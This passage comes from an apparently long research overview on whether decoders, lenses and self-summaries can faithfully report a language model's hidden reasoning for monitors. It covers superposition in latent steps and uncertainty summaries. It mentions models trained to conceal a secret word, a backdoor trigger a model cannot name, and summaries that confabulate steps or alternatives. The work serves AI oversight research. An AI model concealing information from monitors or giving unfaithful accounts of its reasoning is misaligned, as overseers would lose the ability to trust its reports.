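| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the gender of the person in a biography? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the news story about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the text in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The text lost little information about broad topic and tense but almost all information about language. Chalnev had trained the decoder only on English, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5 percent on the language question.

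Chalnev found a starker loss in arithmetic by taking the hidden state at the end of expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and looking for the answer in the description. For 50 expressions with two-digit answers, the description never contained the exact answer and had the right first digit 52 percent of the time. A probe on the same layer read the first digit correctly every time. The state therefore contained the digit, so this is a clear case of lossiness in the sense of I(Z;Y) − I(S;Y).

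The probe does have an advantage, since its user chooses the question in advance and supplies examples with known answers. The decoder has to write without a question, but this also lets it mention things nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the descriptions well before the reply began. This led them to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask a decoder that only answers questions.

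### Describing a silent calculation

Most of these tests concern facts about a text, but monitoring latent reasoning requires knowing its steps. A group of researchers tested whether decoders could reveal those steps when a model solves a math problem without writing anything down. They used about 900 competition problems, roughly two thirds from American middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. They told the models to answer immediately and decoded the hidden state at the last position before the answer, using the decoders Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it revealed the model's answer, method, intermediate values and mistakes, and whether these formed a coherent chain.

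The best descriptions looked like brief notes on a calculation. Gemma answered 2 when asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer. For a problem about how many bottles of water 12 boys and 3 leaders would need at 3 bottles each, the description included the intermediate value of 15 people but not the addition that produced it. Descriptions this clear were rare. Many included several numbers without indicating which one the model would choose, and few contained a coherent chain of steps.

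The descriptions almost never explained Gemma's errors. Gemma got 763 problems wrong, and only 3 percent of the descriptions for these contained even an ambiguous hint of the mistake, with two containing a reasonably clear one. One of those two was for a problem that asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. According to the description, Gemma was looking for the smallest pseudoprime, which would explain 561. But Opus 4.7 could easily guess this mistake from the problem and the answer alone.

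The researchers tried to confirm such explanations by editing the mistake out of the description, rebuilding a hidden state from each version, and adding the difference to Gemma's hidden state. This corrected the answer in 11 of 65 promising cases. Adding the difference from a random other problem corrected 10 of 65, so a successful edit is little evidence that the description contained the real cause.

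Some of the missing steps may not have been in the hidden state. The decoder reads a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, where the calculation may not have finished. A probe at that layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than a constant guess, while a probe at the last layer was right about 80 percent of the time. The researchers had little data to train these probes, so the check is weak, but the decoder may have omitted some answers because the state didn't contain them yet. Chalnev's probe ruled out this explanation for the first digits of the simple sums.

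Gemma and Llama also solved only 15 and 18 percent of the problems, respectively, and may often have guessed, with no reasoning to report. The results don't show how well a decoder would work with a stronger model, or with a model such as Coconut, whose latent steps are spread over several positions and would need a decoder trained on them.

### Reading the state or guessing from the text

Even plausible steps in a description might not come from the hidden state. A decoder is a language model, so it could infer the problem from the state and then solve it itself. In the math test, the real descriptions rebuilt the states no better than one could reasonably do by inventing descriptions from the problem and the model's answer.

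Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two earlier kinds of decoder. They use "privileged information" to mean information that can be learned from a model's internal states but not from its input or by prompting it. They first tested simple facts, such as a country's currency. A trained decoder given the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64 percent accuracy, and so did a model given only the input text. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model did better, at 68 percent compared with the decoder's 61. High scores on these questions therefore can't show that a decoder is extracting knowledge from the studied model.

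For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained the studied model on biographies that the decoders had never seen, each giving six attributes of an invented person. Both decoders scored zero on all six. But in a related experiment, even a linear probe choosing among at most ten answers was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time, so the states may have held little readable information about these attributes.

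In the reverse test, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the decoder but not to the studied model. The studied model's hidden states shouldn't have contained those facts, yet the trained decoder gave the "right" attribute 12 to 45 percent of the time. Guessing among ten or fewer options could explain the lowest scores, but probably not the highest. The decoder had apparently recognized the names and supplied the facts from its own training. A monitor may therefore read a description that includes a sensible step the decoder took and the studied model didn't.

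Li and colleagues worked with 8-billion-parameter models and did not test natural language autoencoders. Some evidence from those autoencoders points the other way. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the trained model and had a decoder describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. The subtraction should remove most of what comes from the input text, and a decoder built for the original model would have had no obvious other source for the word.

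Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer causal evidence that a description of a hidden state pointed to something that influenced the model's next line. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references to mouse references, reconstructed a hidden state from each version and added the difference to the model's state. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

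### The part of a state that a model can report

Decoders try to describe a whole hidden state, but the model itself may be able to report only a small part of it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with people, who can describe their plans for a shopping trip but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. In the technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers look for the reportable part with a tool called the Jacobian lens:

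lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

W is the matrix that scores each token in the vocabulary, and norm rescales the vector. J is a matrix for one layer. It describes the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in a state at that layer on the model's final-layer states at the same and later positions. The result is a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

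The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of a hidden state that they can build from a small number of these word directions, usually at most 25. It accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states. When they isolated the vector for a concept, such as a sport, only about 6 to 7 percent of its variance lay in the J-space.

That small part largely determined the model's answer. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the item's vector with another item's, for example soccer's with rugby's. Replacing only the J-space part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing only the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, that rate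 fell to zero.

These figures show that explained variance can be a poor measure of importance. In principle, a reconstruction could miss the entire J-space and still explain 90 percent of the variance. In the informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, reconstruction of the J-space part was nearly at its best after the warm start, and about 95 percent of the later improvement came from outside the J-space. A rising FVE may therefore be weak evidence that descriptions are capturing more of what the model could report.

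The rest of the state also affects what a model does. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and correctly continued with "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the researchers asked beforehand what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model used the property in both cases, but could readily report it only when the question called for it. A model's own account could therefore omit something that shaped its answer. Asking in advance might not reveal what the state would have been without the question, because the question changes it.

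Models with a suppressed J-space could still write fluently and understand their input, but they struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that much of the deliberate reasoning passes through the reportable part, which is encouraging for anyone checking it. The boundary is only approximate, since the basic lens covers concepts that fit in a single token and may miss those that need a phrase.

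An outside decoder receives the whole state, so it isn't confined to the J-space. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be in a form that language models cannot express. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The researchers are uncertain whether their decoder would reveal the trigger.

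## Alternatives held at the same time

A written trace gives one step at a time, even when the model scored two possible next steps about equally. Coconut's latent steps don't require choosing one, so in principle a single state can represent several candidate steps at once, which researchers call superposition. If a model reasons this way, a verbal summary that follows one line of reasoning omits the others. Researchers have proved that such states are possible and have found them in small models trained for the purpose. In models first trained to write ordinary text, most of the evidence suggests that they don't occur.

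### Searching a graph in parallel

The clearest case comes from *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which studies a puzzle about a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way arrows between them. The model receives the arrows, a starting node and two possible destinations, and must work out which destination it can reach by following the arrows. The ProsQA puzzles have this form, since "every dax is a wug" amounts to an arrow from dax to wug.

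Suppose a graph has five arrows: A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E and F → D. The question is whether A leads to E or to F. The answer is E, by way of C. The branch through B ends at D, because the arrow between D and F runs from F to D.

Zhu and colleagues chose the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that it solves any such puzzle up to a set size. Every node has its own direction in the space of hidden states, at right angles to all the others. After c latent steps, the state is

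t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of nodes within c arrows of the start, |V_c| is the number of nodes in that set, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The factor in front keeps the vector's length at 1. In the example, with each letter standing for a node's embedding, the states are

t₀ = A
t₁ = (A + B + C) / √3
t₂ = (A + B + C + D + E) / √5

The first layer gathers the two ends of each arrow into one position. The second layer compares the current state with the start of every arrow and adds the node at the other end wherever they match. At t₁ it finds B → D and C → E in the same operation. A filter then removes nodes with negligible weight and makes the remaining weights equal. To answer, the model compares the final state with the two destinations. In t₂, E has a weight of 1/√5 (about 0.45) and F has none, so the model answers E.

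The number of latent steps depends on the graph's diameter, which is the length of the shortest route between the two nodes farthest apart. The number of nodes can grow much faster than the diameter. If every node has arrows to three new ones, the set of reached nodes grows from 1 to 4, 13, 40 and 121 in four steps. A written search that follows one branch at a time may have to name most of those nodes before it finds the right one.

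For models with a fixed number of layers, the best written method that Zhu and colleagues know of takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, cite that figure as a proven minimum, but Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether fewer written steps would be enough and list the minimum as an open problem. The parallel search needs vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are nodes if each node has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, though Zhu and colleagues note that nearly perpendicular directions would need fewer dimensions.

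The state contains a set of nodes, which carries less information than a set of paths. If the example had the arrows B → E and C → D in place of B → D and C → E, all three states would be the same, so someone who saw only the states couldn't tell whether the route to E ran through B or C. A summary that reads "the model followed A, C, E" would have taken the route from the prompt rather than from the states.

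### What trained models contain

A hand-built model shows only that superposition is possible. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. It solved almost all of them using latent steps. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps solved about 75 percent, and a 12-layer model that also wrote them out solved 83 percent. Guessing would solve 50 percent.

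They then looked at the model's attention scores, which set how much a layer draws from each earlier position. At the first latent step, arrows from nodes the search had reached had an average score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the others. By the fourth step the gap had narrowed to 0.29 versus 0.12, but arrows on the correct route still scored 2.23. The states were also closest to the nodes the search had just reached, and closest of all to those on the correct route. The trained model therefore searched routes in parallel but favored some over others, so a description of its states would need to give the weight of each node as well as its name.

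The preference could come from the training examples, which always showed the correct route. But Zhu and colleagues also trained a version using a randomly chosen node from those just reached as the target, and it developed much the same pattern, which they don't explain.

It is also odd that training on a single route produces a state with several. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model, in which each latent step updates the weight of a node v as follows:

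new weight of v = old weight of v + μ · (total weight of reached nodes with an arrow to v)

μ measures how strongly the model follows arrows. No new nodes enter the state when μ is zero, and nodes with many incoming arrows far outweigh the rest when it is very large. Training rewards the model for predicting the next node on the demonstrated route, so μ rises at first. But that node often isn't the one with the most incoming arrows. When it isn't, raising μ too far makes the predictions worse, so μ settles at a finite value and the other nodes keep a comparable weight. If training instead rewards the model for predicting any node within reach, μ grows without limit.

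The proof covers one layer with simplified attention. In a full two-layer model that reached 96.2 percent accuracy, the nearest measurable equivalent of μ leveled off, as the theory predicts, after about 125 passes through the training data.

Under the update rule, a node with arrows from two equally weighted reached nodes gains twice as much weight as a node with an arrow from only one of them, whether or not either node leads to the destination. A large weight may therefore reflect how many routes lead into a node rather than whether the model will need it.

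Gu and Fu show that the training signal matters too. They trained a related model on random graphs that needed three steps and measured the cosine similarity between its final state and the equal-weight mixture, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.69 when training corrected every step and 0.37 when it corrected only the last one, because the signal fades as it passes back through the earlier steps. But correcting every step required Gu and Fu to specify which nodes each state should contain. That is easy for a graph, but few people could list every reasonable next step in an ordinary argument.

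### Three reports of one state

Suppose that after one step on the small graph, a trained model gives B a weight of 0.6 and C a weight of 0.4, leaving A aside. The correct route runs through C, so the model gives more weight to the wrong branch.

The model can still answer correctly without having to abandon B or switch to C. Under the update rule, D gains 0.6μ, E gains 0.4μ and F gains nothing. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the answer step also boosts the two nodes named in the question, E and F. If that boost is large enough to lift E above D, the model answers E, because E also scores higher than F.

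A summarizer could describe the state after the first step in at least three ways:

| Report | Is C present? | Which node leads? | By how much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model moved from A to B." | Omitted | Included | Omitted |
| "The model was considering B and C." | Included | Omitted | Omitted |
| "The model gave B a weight of 0.6 and C a weight of 0.4." | Included | Included | Included |

The report that names only B makes the correct answer look unfounded. A reader who checks it against the graph will find that B leads only to D, and may conclude that the model guessed. The report would be the same if the state had not contained C.

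The unordered list shows that C was available, but it would also fit weights of 0.99 and 0.01, or of 0.4 and 0.6, so the reader can't see that the model favored the wrong branch. That could matter for a model that drops lightly weighted nodes, because it would have missed the answer if C's weight had been slightly lower.

The weighted list is the most informative, but many readers would take 0.6 to mean that the model assigned B a 60 percent chance of being right, when the weight may only reflect the number of arrows leading into B. The list also doesn't show whether the model later used C. To find that out, a researcher would have to remove C from the state and see whether the answer changed. The list also grows with the search. After four steps in the graph with three arrows per node, it would have 121 entries.

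### Why prose follows one path

With weights like those in the example, a model that had to write the next node would probably write "B" and continue from there. Zhu and colleagues compare this to the collapse of a quantum superposition. The model could then follow B to a wrong answer or back up and write a second attempt, but the text would still record only one path at a time.

A summarizer that describes a latent state has the same difficulty, since it is usually a language model that also writes one word at a time. Once it has named B as the next step, it tends to continue writing about B. The accounts of reasoning it learned from, written by people and models, also mostly describe one step at a time, linked by words like "first", "then" and "therefore".

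Describing a parallel search as a sequence of steps can add false statements as well as leave things out. A summarizer that knows about both branches might write, "The model tried B, found that it led nowhere and turned to C." This sounds like careful reasoning and describes the graph correctly, but the model had both nodes in its state from the first step and never turned from one to the other.

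Prose can describe a parallel search. The sentence "From A one can reach B and C, and from those D and E" covers the whole example. But a faithful description must mention every node, so a short summary of a large search has to group nodes or leave some out. How often real summarizers reduce a parallel search to one path is an open question. The graph experiments interpreted the states by comparing them with node embeddings, not by having a summarizer describe them.

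### Testing whether language models use superposition

This matters only for models that hold alternatives at the same time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested three kinds of models: pretrained models using Soft Thinking, pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and small models trained from scratch with latent steps.

Soft Thinking deliberately gives the model several alternatives at once by averaging the embeddings of likely next tokens. At every fiftieth step of a solution, the researchers ran the model twice, once with the mixture and once with only its most probable token. The mixture made almost no difference to the resulting hidden states, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, and 0.998 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

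One reason is that there was little to mix. In QwQ-32B, the average entropy of the mixtures was about 0.26 bits, roughly that of two tokens with probabilities of 96 and 4 percent. Pretraining seems to be another reason, because learning to predict the next token apparently teaches a model to commit to one. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B artificial mixtures with equal weights, its last layers still narrowed them down to a confident prediction. This effect grew stronger over the course of Pythia's training and was absent in a copy with random weights.

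Even in the more evenly balanced mixtures, the alternatives were seldom rival ideas. They tended to be prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{". A weighted list of these tokens would be accurate, but a reader would learn nothing about the reasoning from it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel exploration would have to combine whole strategies, such as solving a problem by algebra or by geometry, and they leave this for future work. The reader of a summary loses nothing if it omits an alternative bracket, but might if it omits an alternative strategy.

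For the trained models, the researchers removed the latent steps and measured accuracy on ProsQA again:

| Model | With latent steps | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
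| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models lost at most 1 percentage point, and their hidden states suggest why. When the researchers projected the states onto the vocabulary, the final answer dominated throughout. In a model trained to write its steps, the next node on the route dominated early, and the answer dominated only at the end. The fine-tuned Coconut model seems to have found the answer in a single pass over the question and then carried it through the latent steps.

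This result weakens the original explanation for Coconut's success on ProsQA, because a model that scores just as well without its latent steps can't owe its accuracy to a search carried out in them. That matters especially because Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to reward exploring several routes. Fine-tuned GPT-2 still did much better with Coconut training (99.0 percent) than with written steps (85.3 percent).

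The models trained from scratch did depend on their latent steps. Their states favored the correct next node but left substantial probability on its neighbors, as in the earlier graph experiments. The pattern persisted even when the researchers first trained the model on written steps.

The drop from 94.5 to 13.8 percent probably overstates how much the search contributes. Each puzzle offers two answers, so a model guessing between them would get about 50 percent. A score of 13.8 percent suggests that, without its latent steps, the model often named neither. Its training may explain this, since it learned to name an intermediate node after a few latent steps and the destination only after the full number. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the two-layer model three more times, and removing the latent steps lowered average accuracy from 96.0 to 30.9 percent, which is still below chance. The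 drop is strong evidence that the model needs its latent steps, but the evidence that those steps contain alternatives comes from reading the latent states.

Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768 numbers per state reached 96.0 percent, while one with 12 layers and 320 numbers per state reached 72.4 percent. The deeper model hardly used its latent steps, since it still reached 70.0 percent without them. The advantage of width fits the hand-built model, which needs room in the vector for every node it keeps.

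Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test recurrent-depth models such as Huginn-3.5B, or models that learn their latent steps through reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether superposition occurs in those designs. They also point out that a model might carry out steps inside its ordinary layers, where their tests wouldn't find them.

### A sign of several answers, without the answers

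A broader audit gives some trained models more credit. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, set out four properties that a latent step should have if it is to replace written reasoning:

- **Causality:** replacing the written reasoning with the latent step leaves the model's later predictions unchanged.
- **Minimality:** the latent step keeps what the output needs and discards the rest of the input.
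- **Separability:** outputs with different meanings have distinguishable latent steps.
- **Stability:** the latent step doesn't depend on how the model happens to word an answer, and it preserves the range of answers that the model might give.

Of the four tests, stability concerns alternatives. Seddik and Fard had each model answer every question eight times and grouped the answers by meaning. They then checked whether the latent vector could be used to predict if there was more than one group. For the three methods that need no training, including Soft Thinking, the vectors did no better than an embedding of the question, and these methods also failed the other three tests. For CODI and SIM-CoT, which use written reasoning to train latent steps, the vectors passed every test except minimality.

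The stability test measures only one bit per question, which is whether the model's answer varies between attempts. If a model answers 12 in some attempts and 15 in others, a vector can pass by indicating that the answers vary, even if neither 12 nor 15 can be recovered from it. A summarizer could then truthfully write that the model might have answered differently, but could not list the alternatives. Several possible answers also don't imply that one state holds several paths, because the model may only split between them later, when it samples words. The audit covered Coconut's mechanism only in untrained form, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over trained Coconut models.

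### Latent steps with little in them

*The Weight of Silence* describes a chess model whose latent steps seem to contain almost nothing about the position on the board. The model, a version of Qwen3-14B, takes four latent steps, writes part of an explanation and then names a move. In one test, the researcher replaced all four latent vectors with an average vector that was the same for every board. The share of legal moves stayed at 48 percent. After reinforcement learning, the share was 58 percent with or without the replacement, and the replacement left the model's move, legal or not, unchanged on 92 of 100 boards. Using random vectors of the same length did no harm either.

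The vectors barely changed from board to board (cosine similarity of about 0.99). To check that the contents were not merely hard to read, the researcher tried the Jacobian lens on ordinary written chess analysis, where it identified the piece the model was about to mention about 94 percent of the time. At the latent steps, it returned mostly incoherent words that were similar regardless of the board. If a summary of these steps listed the moves the model had weighed, the list would almost certainly have come from something other than the steps' contents.

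Before reinforcement learning, the same model declared checkmate on 19 of 100 boards where there was none, and justified the claim in nearly the same words each time. On a standard measure of text similarity, explanations of false checkmates from different boards averaged 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of real moves. These explanations were part of the model's output, not summaries of its latent steps, but they show that detailed, convincing reasons can follow a template that has little to do with the case.

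The study has one author and one training run per version, and legal moves are a modest test of reasoning, since the model found the best move only about 10 percent of the time. The study also discusses contrary evidence from Switch, a latent reasoning model for math. On problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps, replacing those steps with random vectors of matching length lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, so the content of latent steps may matter more in Switch.

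### When a report of parallel search is false

So far, the loss of alternatives can be shown in small models trained from scratch on graph puzzles, with wide vectors and training that reaches each latent step. Their states contain nodes that a one-path summary would omit, and the models perform badly without those states. For Soft Thinking and fine-tuned Coconut models, the greater concern is that a summary will describe a search that never took place.

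A fine-tuned model might solve the example graph with E dominating its state from the first latent step. A summarizer might still write, "The model explored B and C in parallel and settled on E." The answer is correct, B and C are the nodes next to A, and the account matches published descriptions of how Coconut works. A reader who checked the sentence against the graph would find no mistake, but the summarizer could have written it from the prompt alone.

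An evaluator can test such a claim by replacing the latent steps with vectors that contain nothing about the problem. If accuracy doesn't fall, the answer didn't depend on a search in those steps. If it does fall, the evaluator still has to read the states, because the replacement may have disrupted the model. In the chess study, all-zero vectors cut the share of legal moves from 58 to 9 percent, but the average vector, which also carried no information about the board, didn't lower it.

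## Graded confidence

A summary can list every option a model considered and still omit how strongly the model favored each one. In the graph puzzles, the weights on candidate steps were hard to interpret because they partly reflected the number of arrows leading into a node. Uncertainty about final answers is easier to study because researchers can estimate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer.

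### The same sentence at 55 and 98 percent

Suppose a system that maintains a server has to free up disk space. It can move old files to an archive, which is safe, or delete them, which isn't. A reviewer reads a summary of the system's reasoning before it acts, and must stop it if the chance that it will delete the files is 10 percent or more. The summary reads: "Archiving the files is the most likely option."

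A summary that says the model will "most likely" archive the files rather than delete them is true whether archiving has a probability of 55 percent or 98 percent. The reviewer should stop the system in the first case, where deletion has a probability of 45 percent, but let it continue in the second, where deletion has a probability of 2 percent. The entropy of the choice is 0.99 bits in the first case and 0.14 bits in the second. The reader can't tell the two cases apart from the summary, because "most likely" gives only the order of the options.

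With two options, a single percentage would be enough. That changes if the system can also ask the user what to do:

| Case | Archive | Delete | Ask the user | Should the reviewer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 43% | 2% | Yes |
| 2 | 85% | 14% | 1% | Yes |
| 3 | 85% | 1% | 14% | No |
| 4 | 98% | 1% | 1% | No |

The summary "The model is 85 percent sure of archiving" fits both case 2 and case 3, but the reviewer should make opposite decisions in them. The full list of weights distinguishes the two cases, but this reviewer needs only a short sentence about the relevant option, such as "The chance of deletion is above 10 percent."

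The meaning of these percentages also depends on how the system picks its action. If it draws an action at random from the distribution, 43 percent is the chance that it deletes the files. If it always takes the most probable option, it will archive them in all four cases, and the 43 percent shows only how close it came to deleting them.

### How people read probability words

Words such as "likely" and "probably", unlike "most likely", indicate a level of probability, but people disagree about which level. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales. "Likely" means 66 to 90 percent for the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 percent for the UN climate panel (IPCC) and 60 to 90 percent for NATO. A 55 percent chance of archiving does not count as likely on any of these scales, even though archiving is the most likely option.

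Readers differ on what these terms mean far more than the scales do. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which people put numbers to 145 terms. On average they took "very likely" to mean 84 percent and "rare" to mean 10 percent, but answers varied widely both between and within studies. If a summary called deletion "rare", the average reader would therefore take the chance to be 10 percent, which is the reviewer's limit.

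Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports on a survey in Scotland in which some members of the public read "likely" as less than 10 percent and others as 100 percent. Of 19 professional forecasters, 10 read "likely" as 50 percent or less when the subject was avalanches, and the lowest estimate was 8 slopes in 100. These low readings may be reasonable, since even a 10 percent chance of an avalanche is high for someone about to cross the slope. But they suggest that people adjust their reading of the word to the stakes, so a reviewer of a dangerous system may read "likely" differently from the person who wrote it.

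According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that each person interprets a given word fairly consistently, but one person may take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent and another at least 75 percent. Other studies contradict the finding that individuals are consistent. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people who could consult the IPCC's table of definitions were only slightly more likely to interpret its terms as intended. They tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

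Writers can also put the numerical range beside the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of doing this in *Verbal probabilities*, such as "very unlikely (05–20%)", with 924 participants and definitions from US intelligence guidelines. Even a reader who understands this phrase perfectly can't tell whether the probability is above or below a 10 percent limit, because the range includes both 6 and 19 percent.

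### Comparing a summary with a model's own answers

To check whether a summary conveys how much weight a model gives each answer, one first has to measure those weights. This is harder for free-form answers than for a choice between fixed options, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris", for example, should count together. The latest version of *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distribution of answers by asking a model the same question 50 times. It calls the result the model's internal answer distribution, but explains that this means only the answers the model could give if sampled repeatedly.

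They judge a summary by how well it predicts the model's next answer. Let A be the set of sampled answers, B a further answer from the same model and S the summary. An ideal summary satisfies

I(A;B) = I(S;B)

which they show is equivalent to

p(B|A) = p(B|S)

Statisticians call an S with this property a predictive sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information in the samples about what the model might answer next. If a model usually answers "Paris" but sometimes "Marseille", a summary that mentions only Paris fails because it gives the reader no reason to expect Marseille. A summary that also includes Orléans fails if the model never gives that answer.

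The SelfReflect score measures how far a summary falls short of this ideal:

1. Draw a new answer from the model and blank out one word.
2. Give a second model, the judge, the question, the summary and the rest of the answer. Record the probabilities it assigns to the missing word.
3. Repeat this with the 50 sampled answers in place of the summary.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

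In one example, the question is who was Australia's first prime minister. The summary gives Edmund Barton 70 percent and mentions Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as possibilities. For the blank in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901", the judge gives "Barton" 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 when it has the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 when it has the samples. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is how much probability one would have to move to turn one set into the other, is about a tenth. The Deakin who became prime minister was named Alfred, but the summary is right to include the mistake because the model makes it, and the score measures how well a summary matches the model's answers, whether or not they are true.

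Kirchhof and colleagues average the distance over 50 new answers, every word in them except common function words, and 1,000 questions per dataset. A perfect summary would score zero. They tested the score on summaries of known quality, using questions where the model gave several answers. Summaries of the form "most likely X, but it could also be Y" scored better than the top answer alone in 95 percent of cases, and better than an unordered list of the possible answers in 74 percent. Summaries with percentages scored better than the unordered list in 83 percent. The score therefore detects a missing answer more reliably than missing information about how likely each answer is.

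SelfReflect scores also agreed with human raters' preferences almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 versus 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). On individual multiple-choice questions, however, the simpler method of asking a model to grade each summary ranked summaries more accurately, so SelfReflect scores are more reliable when averaged over many summaries than when used to judge a single one.

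### How well models described their own answers

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models on factual questions from three datasets. Sixteen were ordinary chat models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, and four had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Each model produced several kinds of summary: a single plain answer, a summary of all the possible answers (with and without first writing out some reasoning about them), and a summary written after reading 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. The table gives scores for six of the models, multiplied by 1,000, with lower scores being better.

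| Model | Plain answer | Asked for all options | Reasoned about options first | Shown 10 samples | Shown 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| QwQ-32B | 96 | 105 | – | 91 | 90 |

QwQ-32B is one of the reasoning models and reasons automatically when asked for all the options, so it has no separate figure.

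Asking models to describe their uncertainty usually made their responses less faithful. For 13 of the 16 chat models, a summary written after reasoning about the options was less faithful than a single plain answer, and all four reasoning models also did worse when asked for a summary. Plain answers do well because models answer many questions the same way every time. Qwen2.5-72B did so for half of the questions, and for those a plain answer is the ideal summary.

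When shown 20 samples of their own answers, 19 of the 20 models scored higher than they did with their plain answers, and the smallest model scored the same. The gains look small, although the score has no natural unit. People who summarized samples from Qwen2.5-72B scored 90, compared with 88 for the model on the same questions, so there may have been little room for improvement.

To see what went wrong without the samples, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-72B's reasoned summaries with its sampled answers on 1,500 questions. The summary hedged on 36 percent of the questions although the sampled answers agreed, and gave a single answer on about 7 percent although they disagreed. Even when hedging was justified, the summary could misstate the possible answers. Asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, the model called July 16, 1679 most likely and suggested August 15,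 1679 as an alternative. The researchers print ten sampled answers to this question, which give ten different dates, none in 1679. The summary correctly shows that the model was unsure, but the alternatives are confabulated.

Training didn't solve the problem. Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 of the better summaries, those written from samples. After 20 passes, its score (lower is better) improved from 93 to 87 on the training questions but only from 94 to 93 on new questions from the same dataset. On another dataset, it worsened from 95 to 98. Direct preference optimization, which trained the model to prefer good summaries over bad ones, also gave no consistent improvement. The model seems to have learned the style of a good summary but not how to report its own distribution.

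An outside summarizer could read a model's samples as well as the model can, so the model's success at summarizing them isn't evidence that it can inspect its own uncertainty. Small samples also miss rare answers. An option with a probability of 10 percent is absent from 35 percent of sets of 10 answers and from 12 percent of sets of 20. A reviewer with a 10 percent limit would need more than 20 samples.

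Sampling also reveals little about latent steps. A Coconut model samples no words until it starts writing, so its latent steps are the same every time it receives the same question. Repeated runs would show how much its answers vary, but not how uncertain any one latent step was.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

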